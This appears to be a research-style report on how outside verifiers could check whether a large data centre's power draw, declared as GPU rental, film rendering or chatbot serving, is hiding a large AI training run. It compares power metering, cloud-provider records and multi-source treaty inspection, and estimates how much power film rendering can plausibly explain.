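# GPU rental, film rendering and chatbot serving as explanations for large power loads

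## What a site's power draw shows and what it leaves open

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the arithmetic of AI models very fast. Developers use accelerators for training, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and for inference, or serving, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. Film studios use GPUs to compute finished images, and rental companies rent accelerators to paying customers. A large AI data centre draws tens or hundreds of megawatts, but its electricity bill doesn't show what the chips were used for.

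Governments that set rules on large training runs need a way to check that they are followed. The verifier is the outside party that does the checking, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, and the declared use is what a site's operator says its accelerators are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into confirming that declared uses are true and within the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. It considers only computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Finding hidden sites of this size is a separate and easier problem, since satellites can easily detect facilities above about 10 MW, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). It is harder to check a known site whose operator has an innocent explanation for it.

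In an invented example, a company runs a site that draws a steady 50 MW, as much as about 42,000 average American households. It declares a commercial GPU business that rents out accelerators, renders films and serves chatbot users. The verifier wants to know whether the site could be training a large model, and whether the declared business could use that much power.

### Why the chips do not settle the matter

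To answer a chatbot user, accelerators pass the user's text forward through a model's layers, mostly by multiplying large matrices. Training starts with the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), but they are of the same sort. Rendering repeats similar calculations of light for millions of pixels, so it also divides well among a chip's thousands of small processors.

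In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of training, inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data) on one computer system with Nvidia H100 accelerators at a US national laboratory. Rahman and Tajdari ran training, inference and rendering jobs across nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre accelerators, though they did not run every job on every GPU. Some chips suit one use better than another, so an inventory of a site's chips is useful, but it will rarely rule out training.

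GPU rental is a commercial arrangement, so knowing that a site rents out GPUs doesn't reveal what they compute. A tenant, a customer that runs its own software on rented accelerators, may render film, serve a chatbot or train a model. An operator can therefore truthfully declare "we rent out GPUs" while a tenant trains a large model in the building.

### From megawatts to chips to training

The conversion has two steps. Divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the cooling, to get the number of chips. Then multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second, and by the length of the run in seconds:

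operations = (site power ÷ power per chip) × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

The usual threshold for a large training run is 10^26 operations, the figure used in several American laws. This estimate assumes H100-class chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and need 1.4 kW, including cooling. One such chip does 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips, which draw about 45 MW. The invented 50 MW site could power nearly 36,000 such chips and finish the run in 81 days. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1.4 kW each, those would draw about 22 MW.

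The figure of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip assumes that an H100 runs at about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, which is 989 trillion operations per second. An operator might do better. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 operations over two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s, under assumptions that Parshall calls generous. That works out to nearly 8 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. A developer could approach this rate by using 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's peak. The 50 MW site would then need only about 40 days.

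Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server, which holds eight of the chips, at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, but real jobs draw less. Vercellino and colleagues cite a measured peak of 8.4 kW for a server of this type, and Parshall assumes 80 percent of the rating. Both figures come to about 1 kW per chip. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Mughees and colleagues assume that a whole site uses 1.1 to 1.2 times the energy of its computing equipment, while Parshall, writing about hidden clusters, assumes 1.6 times. The plausible range is therefore about 1.1 to 1.6 kW per chip, and 1.4 kW is towards the upper end.

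With that range, a 50 MW load could mean 31,000 to 45,000 H100s. Metering error is tiny by comparison, since a meter accurate to 0.5 percent misreads 50 MW by at most 250 kW, or about 180 chips. To narrow the estimate, a verifier should find out which servers are in the building and how the operator cools them.

Newer chips do more per watt, so the same power supports more training. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, is rated at 14.3 kW and does the work of about 18 H100s by Parshall's count. The 1.4 kW figure for the H100 amounts to its rating plus 10 percent for cooling. With the same allowance for the B200 and the same 40 percent utilization, the 90-day run needs about 14,300 B200s and 28 MW, compared with 45 MW for H100s. The table applies these assumptions to sites of four sizes.

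| Site power | H100s | Time to 10^26 operations | B200s | Time to 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 MW | 1,400 | 5.5 years | 1,000 | 3.5 years |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 405 days | 5,100 | 253 days |
| 50 MW | 36,000 | 81 days | 25,000 | 51 days |
| 200 MW | 143,000 | 20 days | 102,000 | 13 days |

Parshall's figures for the GB200 NVL4, a liquid-cooled server from the B200's generation, come to 0.66 kW per H100's worth of computing before cooling, about half the H100's rating. Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kW for a rack of Nvidia's more recent Vera Rubin NVL72. A verifier who still uses H100 figures for a newly equipped site will underestimate what it can train.

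In the top row of the table, a 10^26 run on H100s at 2 MW takes about five and a half years, and no sensible developer would start one that long. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A developer planning a run longer than T would do better to start later, with better chips and methods. If a treaty has slowed progress, Parshall assumes rates of 6, 50 and 3 percent, which make T about two years. Parshall puts today's growth at 1.37 times a year for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, and those two terms alone bring T below nine months.

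This implies a rough minimum power draw. To reach 10^26 operations within two years, a site needs about 5.5 MW of H100s or 3.4 MW of B200s. To reach it within nine months, the site needs about 15 MW of H100s or 9 MW of B200s. The more generous rate with 8-bit numbers would halve all four figures. A site well below the minimum is a poor candidate for such a run, whatever its operator declares, but it could still train smaller models or carry a share of a run spread over several sites.

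### Where the 10^26 line stands in law

US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump rescinded it. Three states have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG, applies to "frontier models", defined as broad, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and its compute threshold matches California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on July 6 with a law that uses the same threshold and also requires yearly independent audits of large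 developers from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so only California's is in force as of December 2026.

Congress could still displace all three. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In mid-November, Londono still described federal legislation as a task for the incoming Congress, and one that would have to survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

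These laws apply to developers, wherever the chips are, and count the operations used to train a single model. California's count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A site's power draw limits its total computing but doesn't show how the operator divided that computing among models. A 50 MW site that spends a year training twenty unrelated models may never train one that crosses the threshold, while a 15 MW site that contributes a third of one run may help train a model that does.

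A ceiling is still useful because it lets outsiders rule out a developer whose sites together used too little energy to have crossed the threshold, though it cannot confirm that a developer did cross it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider how far outsiders can verify who falls under it.

### What a verifier can learn from each kind of reading

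The size of the grid connection, in megawatts, limits how many accelerators a site can run at once. A verifier may learn it before the site opens, since the utility has to plan for the load. It can overstate the site's power use if the operator leaves capacity unused, or understate it if the operator generates power on site. It also does not show what kind of business is using the power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW and notes that a load of that size blends in with those of other large electricity users. Refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants can draw 150 MW or more.

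A site's monthly energy use limits how much computing it can have done. On the H100 assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 97 gigawatt-hours however long the run lasts; on B200s they take about 61. At full load the invented site uses 36 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, enough for 3.7 × 10^25 operations on H100s. If it used only 18 that month, it can have done at most half as many. The true number is probably lower, since idle equipment also draws power. Mughees and colleagues put the idle floor at 20 to 25 percent. For a rule that counts operations, the running total of energy is a better guide than peak power. But a site that ran half its chips all month could have the same monthly total as one that ran all of them for two weeks.

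Hourly load data show how a site's power draw varies over the day and week. These data often exist already, since Parshall reports that about 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States record every 15 minutes or every hour. The load from chatbot serving tends to rise and fall with user activity, and Mughees and colleagues describe pronounced daily and weekly patterns for inference. In hourly data, training looks like a steady industrial load.

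A flat power draw sets a site apart from ordinary commercial buildings. In Parshall's sample of 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor (average load divided by peak load) above 0.9. A flat draw is much weaker evidence of AI training, because a full rental business or a long queue of rendering work could also produce it. With hourly data, a verifier can test whether the load fits the operator's account of how the site is used. If an operator claims to serve office workers in one time zone, but the site draws as much power at four in the morning as during working hours, the operator needs to explain the mismatch.

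Power readings taken several times a second give evidence of how the chips are working together. During training, a site's power can fall from near full load towards its idle level within seconds and recover just as fast, and an hourly average hides these dips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the training cadence, a regular rise and fall in power about once a second, and needs a meter that samples at least twice a second. The evidence for the method so far comes from simulated power data. An ordinary billing meter is too slow, so the verifier would have to install a faster one, for instance by clamping it to a cable that feeds the site, and keep it out of the operator's control. Even a clear sign of training would not show whether the model belongs to the operator or to a tenant. The verifier needs customer records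 to establish that.

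## Four views on how a declared use should be checked

Researchers and companies disagree about how a verifier should check a declared use, partly because they have different cases in mind. Some favour physical measurement, such as power metering, while others prefer the customer records that cloud providers keep for their own purposes. A third group thinks that no single kind of evidence is enough, and many cloud companies object to the burden the checks would place on honest customers.

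### Measuring from outside the operator's control

The operator of the invented 50 MW site owns the chips, keeps the logs and employs the staff. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, most evidence therefore depends on the operator's hardware or people, whether it comes from chip logs, taps on the network between chips or interviews with engineers. A power meter avoids this problem because the verifier chooses it and seals it against tampering. It also requires no changes to the site's existing equipment.

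Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, apply the same reasoning to telemetry, the power, temperature and clock speed figures that a chip reports about itself. A dishonest operator could falsify these figures because they reach the verifier through the operator's software, and better analysis would not help. The operator can change what an outside probe picks up only by changing the computing itself. In the paper's tests, disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent.

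Training should be distinguishable from serving by a chip's power draw because it includes a step that serving lacks. After the forward and backward passes, the optimizer updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, which would make the chip's power draw dip briefly. Using a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100, they distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

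Their probe took ten million readings a second, about a million times as many as a meter for a rack or a whole site would take. The probe needs access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring, and a verifier could hardly fit one to each of 36,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues give up that detail to use a single meter, which works only if the training cadence is still visible in the site's combined load.

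The same three researchers are far less hopeful about measuring the quantity of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain that the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Because the same energy can support very different amounts of work, they conclude that power limits hidden computing "only weakly on its own". They expect a meter to reveal the kind of work better than its quantity. Their evidence is stronger for the claim about quantity than for the claim about kind, since they measured energy use per operation on real A100 chips (an older Nvidia model) but tested site-level detection only on simulated data.

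At a GPU rental site, knowing the kind of work may not be enough to tell whether it is permitted. Some tenants may lawfully train small models, and a meter would detect those runs too. To tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, the verifier has to know its size, and Kimpson and colleagues accept that this means relying on the weaker measurement again.

### Using what cloud providers already know

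Governments already require banks to verify customers' identities and keep records to stop money laundering, and airlines to check passengers and turn some away. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want companies that rent out computing to play a similar role between AI developers and regulators. A cloud provider knows who its customer is, which hardware the customer rented and for how long, because it needs these facts for billing. The hardware and hours would be very hard for a customer to falsify.

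Rental hours also limit how much computing a tenant can do. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a tenant renting 1,000 of them for 90 days can do about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold, whatever software it runs. Few customers of any provider rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a provider could ignore nearly all of its customers.

For the few that remain, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider verify the customer's identity and ask what the hardware is for. Software would then compare that declaration with readings of chip activity and network traffic, and staff would follow up on unclear cases. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such readings to tune their services.

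Heim and colleagues don't want providers to read customers' code or data, which limits what a provider can confirm. They also worry about errors. Published classifiers have reached about 95 percent accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If the errors fell evenly, a provider with 200 honest large customers would wrongly report ten.

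The invented site poses a bigger difficulty because the provider is the company under suspicion and the bills are its own. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to companies that supply computing to themselves, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal. This would give the verifier more records, but the records would be no more independent of the operator.

### Combining several independent checks

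The people who want several checks are planning for a harder opponent, a government that has signed a treaty and intends to break it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from the premise that every verification tool is imperfect, so a verifier often has to combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat will exploit whichever part of the scheme has the weakest evidence. Excellent proof that the declared work took place is therefore not enough if the proof that no other work took place is poor.

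Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence: features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These fail for different reasons, so an operator that fooled a meter would still have to keep its engineers quiet. A chip's security features are only as reliable as the supplier that made them, while a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

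Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it "likely difficult" to classify chip activity from power and similar readings when the opponent is a state, though temporary access to the code would help. They wrote this two years before the two metering studies, so their forecast doesn't account for those results. They think physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, because inspectors can visit a site, count its chips and install cameras.

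Inspectors could also limit the network capacity between small groups of chips, leaving enough for a chatbot's text but too little for the data exchange that training across many groups requires. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising. It would suit an operator that declares only chatbot serving, since the verifier could rule out a large training run without having to recognise training. A rental business would find it harder to accept, because some tenants pay for fast connections.

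Using several checks also lets the verifier respond to an unclear result in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that it first ask for clarification, then investigate a narrow point, and only later demand a pause or impose a partial penalty. A false alarm at the first stage only requires the operator to explain, which makes a 5 percent error rate more tolerable. For rented chips, where either the tenant or the provider may be responsible for a violation, they suggest requiring providers to report violations. A report would then direct suspicion at the tenant, while a provider that stayed silent would come under suspicion itself.

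This approach takes time and needs a lot of access. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Scher and Thiergart say most of their methods need years of research. For now, a verifier would have to rely mainly on inspections, interviews and whatever meters it can install.

The approach could also cover many more businesses. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could split one training run across many sites, so verifiers might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Under the earlier assumptions, 5,000 H100s draw about 7 MW.

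### Counting the cost to honest customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) reports that the proposal drew 522 comments. The proposal rested partly on the now-rescinded Executive Order 14110, but the objections would apply to any similar scheme.

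The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centres and domain registries, argued that the rule would affect many people besides foreigners, because a provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, including people who only want to start a blog. With fines of up to $250,000 per violation, a cautious company would check everyone. The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey of global banks in which one customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

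A bank's review is a poor guide to what a web host would have to do. These costs also matter less if the verifier asks only about very large tenants. A hundred reviews at the top of that range would cost $450,000, a small sum for a site with tens of thousands of accelerators. The delay would be more serious, because a 210-day review would outlast the 81-day run that the invented site could complete. The provider would therefore have to finish its checks before handing over the chips.

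The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include major cloud providers, is mainly concerned about privacy. European law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and sixteen American states had broad privacy laws by April 2024. CCIA warned that foreign spies would target the new stores of customer data, and that other governments might copy the rule to find dissidents and journalists. It also expected malicious customers to get past the identity checks. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) added that collecting the data could breach companies' existing contracts.

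*Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the company feared customers would move to foreign providers or to less secure computers of their own. Amazon has a commercial interest in saying so, but a verifier should take the point seriously, because customers who leave take their records with them. Heim and colleagues share the concern, saying that their scheme could make American providers less attractive abroad and that it depends on many countries adopting it.

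The sharpest disagreement is about what providers can see. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the department that providers cannot monitor customers' workloads and so cannot know who is training a model. Heim and colleagues' interviews contradict this, though there were only six. Distinguishing the software from the load it puts on the chips resolves part of the conflict. A provider that doesn't know which model a tenant is running may still notice that 10,000 accelerators have been busy for two months.

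The coalition also pointed out that the owner of the hardware may never deal with the end customer. Resellers often do that and keep their customer lists private, so even an honest operator of the 50 MW site might be unable to name everyone who uses it. The coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models, which would give a verifier another unchecked declaration.

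Some supporters and opponents of identity checks agreed that the department should handle AI reporting separately. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, asked for this in a joint letter that criticised the identity checks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, backed the identity checks in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* and wanted the department to proceed with those alone for now, in consultation with providers. It also asked the department to explain more clearly what its AI monitoring was for.

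### Different suspects, different checks

The first three approaches come from overlapping groups of researchers, who recommend different tools because they are worried about different people. Baker helped write both papers on site power and the proposal for six sources of evidence. Kulp and Heim also worked on that proposal, and Kulp worked on the single-chip probe. Trager and Egan contributed to both the study of cloud providers and Harack's report.

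At the invented site, the right check depends on whom the verifier suspects. If it suspects a tenant, the operator's bills and usage readings are good evidence, since the operator has little reason to falsify them. If it suspects the operator, those records need independent confirmation, and a sealed meter becomes more valuable. If it suspects that the government is protecting the operator, it should expect interference with any single source, so it needs several. If it suspects nobody and wants to screen every customer, the trade bodies' objections are strongest.

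### Points in dispute

A verifier can first check whether commercial demand for GPU rental, film rendering or chatbot serving is large enough to use 50 MW. If it isn't, the operator's explanation fails, and the verifier can reject it without meters or customer records. If demand could easily fill the site, the power draw is no reason for suspicion, and the verifier has to examine the computing work itself.

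The case for meters depends on whether training looks different on a meter from the honest work around it. Kimpson and colleagues accept that their method detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so batch inference with a similar rhythm could trigger it. A test that reliably tells training from ordinary chatbot traffic could still do badly at a site that processes long queues of stored requests.

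It is also unclear whether a verifier can confirm the amount of work, on which the 10^26 threshold depends. Estimates from energy readings can be far off, and rental hours give only an upper limit, which is reliable only if the operator's records are. Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier could narrow the range by repeating some of the declared work on its own machines, but it would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody can yet check from outside.

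The remaining question is who may see the records, whether meter readings or customer files. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. A slow meter on the feed cable should reveal far less. For more sensitive material, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where software could examine the records without exposing their contents. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing facilities of this kind "a tall order". Until one exists, a verifier can check tenants' names and contracts only by reading them directly, and the trade bodies' privacy objections apply in full.

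## How much power film and visual-effects rendering can explain

Rendering is the easiest of the three commercial uses to estimate, because studios and their suppliers like to publicise how much computing a film took. The largest job they have described in detail probably drew 2 to 4 MW at its peak. Rendering across the whole industry appears to draw less than 50 MW, so it is unlikely to account for a 50 MW site, even if the operator says it does.

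### How a render farm works

An artist builds a scene from digital objects, surfaces and lights. A program called a renderer then follows simulated rays of light through the scene to find the colour of every pixel. Films usually have 24 frames a second, and the renderer can compute each frame without the results of the others. A render farm, the group of computers that does this work, therefore treats frames as separate jobs. Each machine loads a scene from shared storage, computes a frame and writes the picture back, exchanging almost no data with the other machines.

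Rendering jobs can be very small. *RTX 5090 trong Thực Chiến*, by the commercial farm Super Renders Farm, covers seven weeks of logs from spring 2026 for a machine with two Nvidia graphics cards. The scheduler gave each card its own task, and a typical frame took about 24 seconds. Eighteen of roughly 4,900 tasks failed. When a task fails, the farm loses only a few frames, whereas the chips in a large training run have to wait for one another every second or so.

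Simulations of water, fire and cloth are a partial exception. Each moment depends on the one before, so a farm cannot compute the frames independently on different machines. Wētā FX, the New Zealand studio that makes the effects for the *Avatar* films, used to run many simulations on a single machine with a lot of memory. *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026), a befores & afters article sponsored by the chip maker AMD, reports that the studio spread its largest simulations for *Avatar: Fire and Ash* (2025) over several machines. These included an exploding factory ship and a 300-metre fire tornado. Some traffic between machines is therefore normal on a genuine rendering farm.

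Storage is much busier. Wētā's work on *Fire and Ash* took up 140 petabytes of disk space and added 200 to 250 terabytes a day, an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. The daily figure counts only new data, and the machines also have to read scene data.

Demand for rendering rises before a delivery date. Artists look at a shot, change it and send it back to the render farm. Data Center Dynamics reported that this happened about 500 times per shot on average for *Avatar: The Way of Water* (2022). The film had to be ready by the end of 2022, and Wētā's cloud supplier told TVBEurope (2022) that it and Wētā planned backwards from that deadline.

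### The largest documented job

*The Way of Water* needed more computing than Wētā's own data centre could provide, though it is one of the largest in the industry. After 14 months of preparation, the studio used 3.3 billion thread-hours on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in eight months, according to *Avatar*, an AWS blog post. A thread is one stream of instructions on a processor, and most server processors run two per core. Eight months is about 5,840 hours, so the job kept an average of 565,000 threads busy. At its peak, it used more than a million virtual CPUs, the units in which cloud companies rent out processors. Each virtual CPU is usually one thread.

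A reasonable assumption for a modern server is 2 to 4 W per thread. AMD rates its 96-core, 192-thread EPYC 9654 processor at 360 W, so the chip alone draws just under 2 W per thread. The rest allows for memory, cooling and less efficient chips. On that assumption, the film drew 1.1 to 2.3 MW on average and 2 to 4 MW at its peak. Over the eight months it used 7 to 13 gigawatt-hours, which the invented 50 MW site would use in six to eleven days.

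Wētā FX counted 13.6 million thread-hours for the film's most compute-intensive shot. At 3 W per thread, that is 41 megawatt-hours, or about 49 minutes of the site's output.

The cloud figure leaves out Wētā's own data centre, which was also running, but including it would not change the estimate much. The studio's producer David Conley said in The Spinoff's *‘Like seeing the first images from the moon’* (2022) that those eight months produced nearly three times its annual output. That puts a normal year at a little over 1.1 billion thread-hours, an average of only 0.25 to 0.5 MW for a studio that completes 10 to 15 projects a year. The same article reports that the film used up all of Australia's data capacity. This probably refers to the machines that AWS had free there, since the figure of a million virtual CPUs comes from AWS, so it need not imply a load far above 4 MW.

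The published figures aren't always consistent. Data Center Dynamics gives 8,000 thread-hours per frame. A three-hour film with two-fifths of its footage at 48 frames a second has about 363,000 frames, so rendering each one once would take 2.9 billion thread-hours. That leaves almost nothing for the other 499 versions, or for the second image that each 3D frame needs. The 8,000 hours must describe either a frame that takes unusually long to render or only the final-quality render. A verifier who gets a figure like this from an operator should ask for the scheduler's logs, which record the machine and running time of every job.

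### Other films and the whole industry

Other large productions are similar in scale or smaller. An AMD executive said that Pixar's *Elemental* (2023) needed 153,000 processor cores, according to CRN's *Pixar’s ‘Elemental’ Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says* (2024). CRN calculates that this would be just over 1,500 processors if each had 96 cores. With two threads per core, they would draw 0.6 to 1.2 MW in total.

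For *Fire and Ash*, befores & afters reports 1,248,087,308 hours of rendering for the final shots, or 142,000 years "on a single processor". Assuming the work took a year, the average power was between 0.3 and 1.1 MW if "processor" means a thread or a core, and 51 MW if it means a whole 360 W chip. The higher figure would be enough to justify the invented site on its own, but the whole-chip reading can't be right. It would make the job about 70 times as large as the cloud rendering for *The Way of Water*, and Wētā's Eric Saindon says in The Art of VFX's *Avatar* that the newer film used fewer compute hours in total than its predecessor. An operator could still present such a number without its unit, whether honestly or to mislead.

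Ordinary animated features need less. NVIDIA's *Visual Effects Multiplier* describes a farm of more than 50,000 cores spending over 300 million core-hours on one film. DreamWorks also reports over 300 million hours per film in Lenovo's *Creativity Unleashed at DreamWorks Animation*. Rendering a film of that size uses 1.2 to 2.4 gigawatt-hours. An operator would have to render between 180 and 365 such films a year to draw 50 MW continuously.

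NVIDIA's article also puts the world's photorealistic effects and stylised animation at nearly 10 billion core-hours a year. That equals 1.14 million cores running constantly, which would draw 5 to 9 MW on modern servers. The article also says that the industry could save 215 gigawatt-hours by moving to GPUs, and that GPUs cut energy use about fivefold. If that saving is per year, the industry now uses about 270 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 31 MW. This second result is higher because it implies about 13 W per thread, which is plausible only for old servers with few cores. Even at 31 MW, rendering the world's entire output would leave more than a third of the 50 MW site's capacity idle.

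Nvidia sells the GPUs that would replace these farms, so it has no reason to understate their size. Its estimate is rough, and demand may have grown, but if the rendering ran on modern servers, the true total would have to be more than five times the estimate to use all of the site's power.

| Rendering work | Reported amount | Estimated power at 2 to 4 W per thread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Way of Water*, cloud average | 3.3 billion thread-hours in eight months | 1.1–2.3 MW |
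| *The Way of Water*, cloud peak | Over 1 million virtual CPUs | 2–4 MW |
| Wētā in a normal year | About 1.1 billion thread-hours | 0.25–0.5 MW |
| *Elemental* | 153,000 cores | 0.6–1.2 MW |
| *Fire and Ash*, final shots over one year | 1.25 billion thread- or core-hours | 0.3–1.1 MW |
| Whole industry | Nearly 10 billion core-hours a year | 5–9 MW |

If *The Way of Water* had been rendered on servers as inefficient as the 13 W figure implies, its peak power would have been about 13 MW. A verifier who knows nothing about an operator's servers could use that as a generous upper limit for a single film. With modern servers, one exceptional film can account for about 4 MW. The smallest site that could finish a 10^26 training run in two years would draw close to that much, so a load that one film can explain is unlikely to come from such a run.

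### How far GPU rendering has spread

All the film figures above are for CPUs. The claim that a 50 MW site full of accelerators is used for rendering therefore also depends on whether film work has moved to GPUs.

Some film rendering has moved to GPUs. At Super Renders Farm, GPU jobs made up about a quarter of all rendering over a recent 90-day period, and the rest ran on ordinary processors. Wylie Co., a studio that worked on *Dune*, now uses GPUs for nearly everything, including final frames, according to *Visual Effects Multiplier*. Pixar is in between. AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026) says that the studio's farm runs on AMD server processors, but that *Toy Story 5* was the first Pixar feature with final frames from RenderMan XPU, a renderer that can use processors and GPUs together. Pixar introduced it partway through production and kept using the older renderer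 for other parts of the film.

Memory used to be the main obstacle to rendering films on GPUs. A production frame can include huge amounts of geometry and texture, and a GPU works fast only on data that fits in its own memory. Pixar's Dylan Sisson says in VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) that GPUs could not hold such frames ten years ago, but that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can hold 99 percent of Pixar's shots. In the Super Renders logs, the median job needed 5.6 gigabytes and the largest needed about 37, more than the 32 on the farm's newest cards.

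A given film can explain less power when studios render it on GPUs. On one *Toy Story 5* sequence, the new renderer ran up to four times as fast with a GPU as the old one did without. Wylie reports a tenfold cut in energy use. Studios may use part of the saving to render more versions of each shot. An artist who entered a Pixar competition told AMD that faster cloud rendering made ten to twenty extra rounds possible. But if GPUs cut the energy per frame fivefold, studios would have to render five times as much to draw as much power as before.

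### Which data-centre chips can trace rays

Chips designed for rendering have ray-tracing cores (RT cores), circuits that quickly find where a ray of light hits an object. Nvidia's main AI training chips lack them. NVIDIA (2020) says that the A100 has no RT cores, display connectors or video encoder of the usual kind. NVIDIA (2022) says that the company built the H100 mainly for AI, scientific computing and data analysis, "but not graphics processing". Only two of the 66 processor clusters on the H100's server version can run graphics programs. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Requirements*, the documentation for a robot simulator that depends on ray tracing, lists both chips as unsupported because they lack RT cores.

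The evidence for the newer B200 is less direct. A feature table in NVIDIA's *Technical Requirements* for its Omniverse graphics software shows four functions that the Blackwell chips made for graphics support and the B200 and B300 don't, including three that speed up ray tracing. The table does not list the number of RT cores, so a verifier should check that number in the chip's own specification.

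Two other data-centre cards do have ray-tracing circuits. The L40S has 142 RT cores, and Jain reports in *NVIDIA L40S for Omniverse* that studios use it in farms that render final animation frames. NVIDIA's datasheet for the L40S's successor, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, lists 188 RT cores and includes rendering among the card's intended uses. The newer card draws up to 600 W.

A chip without RT cores can still render, since its ordinary arithmetic units can do the same calculations more slowly. Nvidia lists rendering among the A100's uses. But a farm that bought H100s instead of L40S cards would pay more than five times as much for the same amount of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and would not get the ray-tracing circuits. Jain puts the L40S at less than a third of the price of an H100, and the L40S does 91.6 trillion of these operations per second, compared with 51.2 trillion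 for the plug-in version of the H100. An operator that already owned H100s for AI might reasonably render on them in quiet hours, but nobody would fill a new hall with them for film work.

The fast connections between the chips are further evidence against rendering. An H100 in a full server can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, which is about seven times the speed of the ordinary PCIe connection on a plug-in card. NVLink can connect up to 256 H100s, while the L40S doesn't have it. Wētā's entire production of new data for *Fire and Ash* would have used about 0.3 percent of one H100's NVLink capacity. Large simulations could justify a fast network in part of a farm, but at Wētā only a few exceptional scenes needed simulations that large.

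If the invented site contains 36,000 H100s with NVLink and a fast network, the verifier can reject rendering as its main use. The site could still be serving chatbot users instead of training a model.

A hall of RTX PRO 6000 cards would fit the rendering claim much better but wouldn't prove it, because Nvidia sells the card for language models as well as graphics. In *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, Gupte claims the card will run language models up to five times as fast as the L40S, generate video from text 3.3 times as fast and render more than twice as fast.

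### What would contradict a rendering claim

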